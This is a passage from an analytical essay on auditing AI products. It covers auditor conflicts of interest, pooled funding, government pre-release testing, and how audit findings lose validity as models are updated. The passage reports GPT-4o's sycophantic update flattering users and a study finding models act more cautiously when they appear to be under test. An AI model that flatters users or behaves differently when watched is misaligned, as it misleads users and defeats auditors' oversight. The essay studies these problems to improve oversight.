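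Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture raises a more familiar conflict of interest. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said each side expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards from inside Anthropic. But Accenture also earns money by helping other companies adopt AI. In December 2025, it announced a joint business group with Anthropic and plans to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude.

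Under Anthropic's own rule, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, but its consulting sales could suffer if it found that Claude was unsafe. A financial auditor with a similar joint business would have to give up either the audit or the business. Anthropic acknowledges that embedded evaluation does not yet have standards for access or reporting, or a settled system of funding.

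### Remedies and what they cost

Disclosing the auditor's ties to the developer is the cheapest remedy. An audit report could list the auditor's fees from the developer, any consulting or sales work, any free computing credits, and the parts of the product that the developer excluded from the audit. Illinois already requires auditors to describe their conflicts of interest. Disclosure helps a hospital decide how far to trust a report, but it does not change the auditor's incentives.

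Accreditation costs more and should keep out firms that lack the skills. Groves and colleagues recommend certifying people in separate specialisms, so that qualifying to test hiring software would not also qualify someone to test a medical product. Small audit firms would find it harder to enter the market. Certified auditors with bad incentives can still file false reports, as happened in Gujarat.

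Pooled payment, in which every developer pays into a fund that pays the auditors, would deal with the incentive directly. The cost would not be a serious obstacle for frontier developers. At the upper estimate of $600,000 for the most basic type of frontier audit, auditing all six signatories of the accord would cost $3.6 million a year. Anthropic alone expects to spend an average of $200 million a year under its agreement with Accenture. Deciding who runs the fund would be harder, because a board controlled by the six companies would not be independent of them.

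The cost would be a greater burden on small vendors. Gujarat's flat fee was nearly twice what plants had been paying, mainly because it had to cover work that auditors had been skipping. A health service could spread the cost by commissioning one audit of the hospital assistant for all its hospitals and recovering part of the fee from the vendor.

Pooled payment achieves much less if the developer still picks the auditor, since a lenient firm would keep winning work. Someone else therefore has to choose. Because so few organisations are qualified, a public body could choose a frontier developer's auditor from a shortlist and keep it in place for perhaps three years. The developer could object for a stated reason, such as the auditor's work for a competitor. However, the developer could no longer pick the specialists who know its systems best, so some audits would be slower.

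An inspector could then repeat some of the audits. If it chose one in five at random, as in Gujarat, and each repeat cost as much as the original, the six companies' basic audits would cost about $720,000 more a year on average. That is a modest price, and every auditor would know that its work might be checked. The PCAOB's recent history suggests that protecting the inspector from political pressure would be harder than paying for it.

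### Testing by a public body

Governments can also test models themselves, which avoids private auditors' dependence on fees. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has set out how evaluators should decide which systems to test, when, and for which risks. It worked with its American counterpart, CAISI, on Anthropic's safeguards. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic credits the two bodies with materially improving the security of its systems. This is Anthropic's own account, though a company has little reason to exaggerate the faults others found in its product.

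A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is less voluntary than it sounds. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of one of its own models at the government's request.

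A government tester with that much power does not need to please the developer. It may have other reasons to slant its findings, though, because the government also buys AI products and wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so outsiders cannot know what the tests cover or what happens when a model fails.

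Thirty days is also too short to examine how a company keeps its records or handles complaints, and the framework does not cover the thousands of ordinary products that hospitals and employers buy. Public testers could achieve more by doing what the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. They would repeat a random share of the private auditors' tests, without notice, and publish how often the results agreed.

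## How long does a finding hold when the model keeps changing?

A public tester who repeats an auditor's work may get a different answer even if the auditor was careful and honest, because the product may have changed since the audit. Suppose an auditor finds in March that the hospital assistant omits a dose in 1 per cent of summaries, and a second team finds 4 per cent in June. The difference could come from a bad audit, chance or any update the vendor released in between.

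Financial auditors mostly avoid this problem because they report on a period that has ended. If an auditor's opinion on the 2025 accounts was right when signed, it will still be right in 2035. But a hospital using an AI assistant wants to know how it will behave with next month's patients, and an opinion about last year helps only if the product has stayed much the same.

Buyers of SOC 2 reports already face a small version of this gap. A hospital that signs a contract in September may be reading a Type 2 report that covers January through June. The vendor often covers the later months with a "bridge letter", in which management states that its controls have not changed materially since June. The accounting firm doesn't check the letter, so the hospital is relying on the vendor's self-assessment for those months.

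### What can change, and who can see it

Much of an AI product's behaviour comes from parts other than the model itself, and different organisations control them.

| What changes | Example for the hospital assistant | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model company releases a retrained version | The model company |
| Hidden instructions | The vendor tells the assistant to write shorter summaries | The vendor |
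| Safety filters | A filter starts blocking passages about overdoses | Whoever runs the filter |
| Connected tools | The assistant gains access to pharmacy records | The vendor and the hospital's IT staff |
| Retrieved data | The hospital adopts a new form for discharge letters | The hospital |
| Users' habits | Night staff start using the assistant to draft referrals | The hospital, if it looks |

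A vendor that builds on another company's model can often choose a dated version, which protects it from unannounced retraining until the model company retires that version. But the model company can still change its filters, or the software and hardware that run the model, without changing the version name. The vendor's change log would then accurately list no changes, and an auditor hired by the vendor would have no right to inspect the model company's records.

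AIUC, the start-up behind the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, raised this problem in July 2026 with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* argues that a model company's certificate does not show that a bank has properly configured a product built on that company's model. It recommends that authorities and industry work towards having model companies give consistent notice when something changes.

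### Changes that got past the developer

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. That night it changed the model's hidden instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

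OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. The update generally did well on standard sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured flattery. The company released the update because users had responded well. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

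An auditor who had tested the earlier version for mathematical errors could have repeated the test after the update and found nothing wrong, because the fault lay in a property that nobody had tested. OpenAI also had not announced the update prominently, because it expected the effect to be subtle, so an outsider who waited for announcements would not have known to check the new version.

Two faults in xAI's chatbot, Grok, came from the instructions and software around the model, so an audit of the model's weights would have missed them. In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, said that someone had got round its review process, and promised extra checks and round-the-clock monitoring. In July, another change, active for about 16 hours, led Grok to post antisemitic remarks.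 xAI said this change was unrelated to the underlying model.

Anthropic had a less visible problem in August and September 2025, when three faults in the systems that run its Claude models made some answers worse. One fault sent some requests to the wrong servers. It affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 when it began on 5 August, and 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August, after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic. On Amazon's cloud service, the share peaked at 0.18 per cent. Two vendors could therefore have bought the same model and received answers of different quality. Anthropic acknowledged that its own evaluations had not detected the decline users were reporting.

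A product can also become less reliable when nobody changes it. When Covid-19 reached the United States in 2020, the share of patients at 24 hospitals who set off Epic's sepsis warning rose from 9 to 21 per cent within weeks. The patients had changed, so an earlier finding about the alert rate no longer held.

These cases became public because many people noticed the effects or the company chose to explain them. They show that serious changes happen at leading companies, but not how often. A vendor with five hospital customers might never find out that an update had made its summaries slightly worse.

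Even an unchanged model may behave differently when it detects a test. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 study by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, which varied the user's apparent identity while keeping the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. An auditor might therefore measure slightly better behaviour than customers get.

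### How quickly a finding goes out of date

Nobody has measured how often updates undo a property that an auditor has tested, so the rates in this example are invented. Suppose the vendor updates the hospital assistant every three weeks, and each update independently has a 2 per cent chance of undoing a tested property, such as listing every allergy in the record. If nobody repairs the fault, the probability that the property still holds after *n* updates is 0.98ⁿ.

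| Time since the test | Updates | One property still holds | Ten properties all still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 1 | 98% | 82% |
| A quarter | 4 | 92% | 45% |
| Half a year | 8 | 85% | 20% |
| A year | 17 | 71% | 3% |

The last column assumes that the ten properties fail independently. In practice, a bad update would probably damage several at once, so the chance that all ten still hold would be higher than the table shows. Still, a certificate that covers many properties is likely to be wrong about at least one of them long before there is much reason to doubt any particular one.

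More frequent tests shorten the time a fault lasts. With one test a year, the assistant would list allergies unreliably for nearly eight weeks of the year on average. If outsiders tested it every quarter and caught every fault, and the vendor repaired each one at once, the average would fall below two weeks. With a daily automated check, the average would be about eight hours at most.

The vendor's own testing can do as much as a quarterly outside test. If the vendor tests every update before release and stops four out of five faults, the chance that an update undoes the property falls from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The property then has a 93 per cent chance of lasting the year without an outside retest. With quarterly outside tests alone, the probability drops to 92 per cent just before each test. With both kinds of testing, it stays above 98 per cent all year. This is a good argument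 for self-assessment, but it depends on the vendor testing for the right thing every time and acting on the result. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, so its chance of catching that fault was much lower.

Small outside tests also often miss gradual decline. Suppose an update doubles the share of summaries that omit an allergy, from 1 to 2 per cent, and a tester reads 200 summaries. If she raises the alarm when at least five have the fault, she will get a false alarm about 5 per cent of the time when nothing has changed, but will detect the doubling only 37 per cent of the time. With 2,000 summaries and a suitable threshold she would almost always detect it, but reading that many every quarter would be expensive unless software did most of the reading.

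### When a new check is due

A finding needs a rule for when it stops being valid. Four approaches exist, two from audit and two from product law.

| Approach | What triggers a new check | Who decides | What stays unverified in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry conditions (Brundage and colleagues) | A material change, a major release or a serious incident | The auditor, using notices from the company and automated alerts | Changes that the company doesn't report and the monitoring doesn't cover |
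| AIUC-1 | The calendar, with outside tests at least every three months and an audit every year | AIUC's rules set the dates | Updates since the last test |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | A substantial modification | Usually the provider; a notified body if one certified the system | Changes that the provider considers minor or planned in advance |
| US medical-device change plans | A change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The manufacturer, subject to inspection | Whether the manufacturer tested the planned changes properly |

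### Certificates with conditions

Brundage and colleagues propose that each frontier developer's certificate should state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If any of these changed materially, the certificate would automatically lose its status until someone had reviewed the change. Aviation has a similar rule, which requires an organisation to apply to amend its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements.

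The auditor might examine the company's governance and release procedures once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as the model's settings and its answers to standard questions.

It is hard to decide which changes are material, and Brundage and colleagues accept that there is no consensus yet. If every change to the hidden instructions counted, a product updated every three weeks would nearly always be under review, and buyers would learn to ignore the certificate's status. But if only changes the developer expected to matter counted, OpenAI's April update might not have triggered a review, since the company expected it to be subtle.

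AIUC offers banks a list of material changes that includes a new model version, different instructions or filters, extra tools or permissions, a new group of customers, and a serious incident. AIUC would usually retest only what a change affects, if the company can show that the rest is unaffected. That works well for ordinary software, where an engineer can often trace what a change affects.

Showing that a finding still holds is much harder once the model has been retrained. In a 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time on a chosen set of questions unrelated to code. An auditor who retested only the model's coding would have missed this. After any retraining, auditors should also repeat a random selection of the tests that the company considers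 unaffected.

### AIUC-1 and its pairing with SOC 2

AIUC-1 requires tests on a fixed schedule, which avoids much of the argument over materiality because a vendor can't postpone them by calling its updates minor. Fin, a company that sells AI customer-service agents, says in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification* that a certificate lasts 12 months, but only if the product undergoes technical testing at least every three months. The July 2026 version of the standard requires quarterly third-party tests for harmful outputs, outputs outside the product's purpose, customer-defined risks, invented facts and misuse of connected tools.

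According to Schellman (2026), the first firm accredited to audit against the standard, the accredited auditor collects evidence about the vendor's controls and writes a report, while AIUC tests the product's behaviour with thousands of simulated attacks and issues the certificate. Fin says the whole process takes roughly four to ten weeks. A product updated every three weeks would change at least once, and perhaps four times, before it received its first certificate.

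The vendor has more discretion between the quarterly tests. AIUC-1 requires the vendor to document which changes need formal review and to test those changes itself before release. If the vendor decides that shorter instructions need no review, the hospital may be using an untested configuration until the next quarterly test. The standard would be stronger if it required vendors to review, at a minimum, every change on the list of material changes that AIUC recommends to banks.

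Buyers can also easily misread the certificate. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises them to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. It also points out that the vendor chooses which product to certify, and that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. AIUC's founders reply that they would bear losses on the agents they insure, which gives them a reason to test strictly. That is a fair point about insured agents, but it is less reassuring for a certified agent that nobody has insured.

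The joint offering that the AICPA and AIUC announced in October combines this testing with a SOC 2 examination. It is still in a pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. A SOC 2 Type 2 report could show whether the vendor approved its changes properly over six months, and the quarterly tests would show how the product behaved on two occasions in that time. If the accountant found three changes without approval and the next test found more invented doses, the hospital would know which changes to ask about, but not how the assistant had behaved on the days between tests.

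### Modified products in European and American law

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the Act, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. If the system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider set out in advance in its technical documentation do not count as substantial.

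A company that sells software for ranking job applicants would usually decide for itself whether an update is substantial, and repeat its own assessment if it is. It must also collect data on how the software performs after sale. An authority can disagree with the company's decision, but only if it looks at the file. The company has a reason to plan for as many changes as possible at the start, because changes it foresees cannot trigger a new assessment.

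If an outside notified body has certified the system, the provider must tell it about any intended change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate. The certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. That is a long time for a product with 17 updates a year, so the duty to report changes matters far more than the expiry date. These rules do not apply yet, so nobody knows how strictly providers will interpret them.

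American medical-device law relies more on planning changes in advance. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. According to the FDA's guidance, the manufacturer uses the plan to describe the intended changes, explain how it will develop, test and release each one, and assess the benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

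For example, the maker of software that detects bleeding on brain scans might plan to retrain it every year with scans from more hospitals. The plan could allow the company to release a new version only if it detects at least 95 per cent of the bleeds in a set of scans that the company keeps out of training.

This approach sets the test and pass mark before anyone knows the result, so the company can't lower its standard to fit a disappointing version. The FDA relies on the company to run the test honestly but can inspect the records later. The plan works best for a product that does one measurable thing. The maker of a general assistant would struggle to list every change in advance, and a vendor using another company's model could hardly promise to test updates it wasn't told about.

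A hospital could borrow the idea for its contract with the vendor even where the law does not treat the assistant as a medical device. The two would agree on which updates the vendor may release, which tests each update must pass, and which changes need the hospital's consent. The hospital could then have an outsider repeat some of the tests.

### Whether only the developer can keep pace

Supporters of self-assessment are right that no outsider can match the developer's speed before release, since the developer has access to each update first. Even the most basic frontier audit takes weeks, and customers may be using another version by the time it ends.

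Outsiders can automate much of their own testing, though. A hospital could send 500 made-up patient records to the live assistant every night and have software check whether each summary contains the allergies and doses from the record. If a model company changed something without notice, the hospital might see the effect the next morning, before the vendor knew about it. The hospital would need to replace some of the records regularly, in case the vendor tuned its product to them.

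Such monitoring finds only the faults that someone thought to measure. People who read a random sample of real conversations can notice others, and might have recognised ChatGPT's flattery quickly. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour without it detecting them. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. His objection is more serious for frontier models, where the first sign of a problem could be an attack, than for an assistant that a hospital can switch off after finding that it omitted a few allergies.

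An outsider can also audit the developer's release process, much as a financial auditor tests a company's controls instead of checking every contract. The hospital assistant has 17 releases a year, few enough for the auditor to examine them all. The auditor would check whether the vendor tested each version before release, whether the version passed, and who approved it if it did not pass.

An audit of OpenAI's release process could have found that no release test covered flattery and that the company had overruled its testers' doubts about the April update. OpenAI has since promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release and to announce even subtle updates, and an auditor could check whether it keeps those promises. At xAI, an auditor could have tested whether Grok's instructions could be changed without approval. But a developer can follow a good process and still release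 a bad update, so an audit of the process must be combined with tests of the product.

Evaluators who work inside a frontier developer could follow changes as they happen, as METR's team now can at Anthropic. Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, which favours this arrangement. He also fears that evaluators who share an office and a social life with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators every year or two would reduce that risk, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

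Only the developer can therefore keep pace with changes by testing before release, but others can keep pace by checking afterwards. Even a vendor may fall behind if it builds on another company's model, because it may learn of a change no sooner than its customers do. A hospital can partly address this in its contract by requiring the vendor to use a dated version of the model where one exists, pass on any notice of change within a day or two, and let the hospital run nightly tests.
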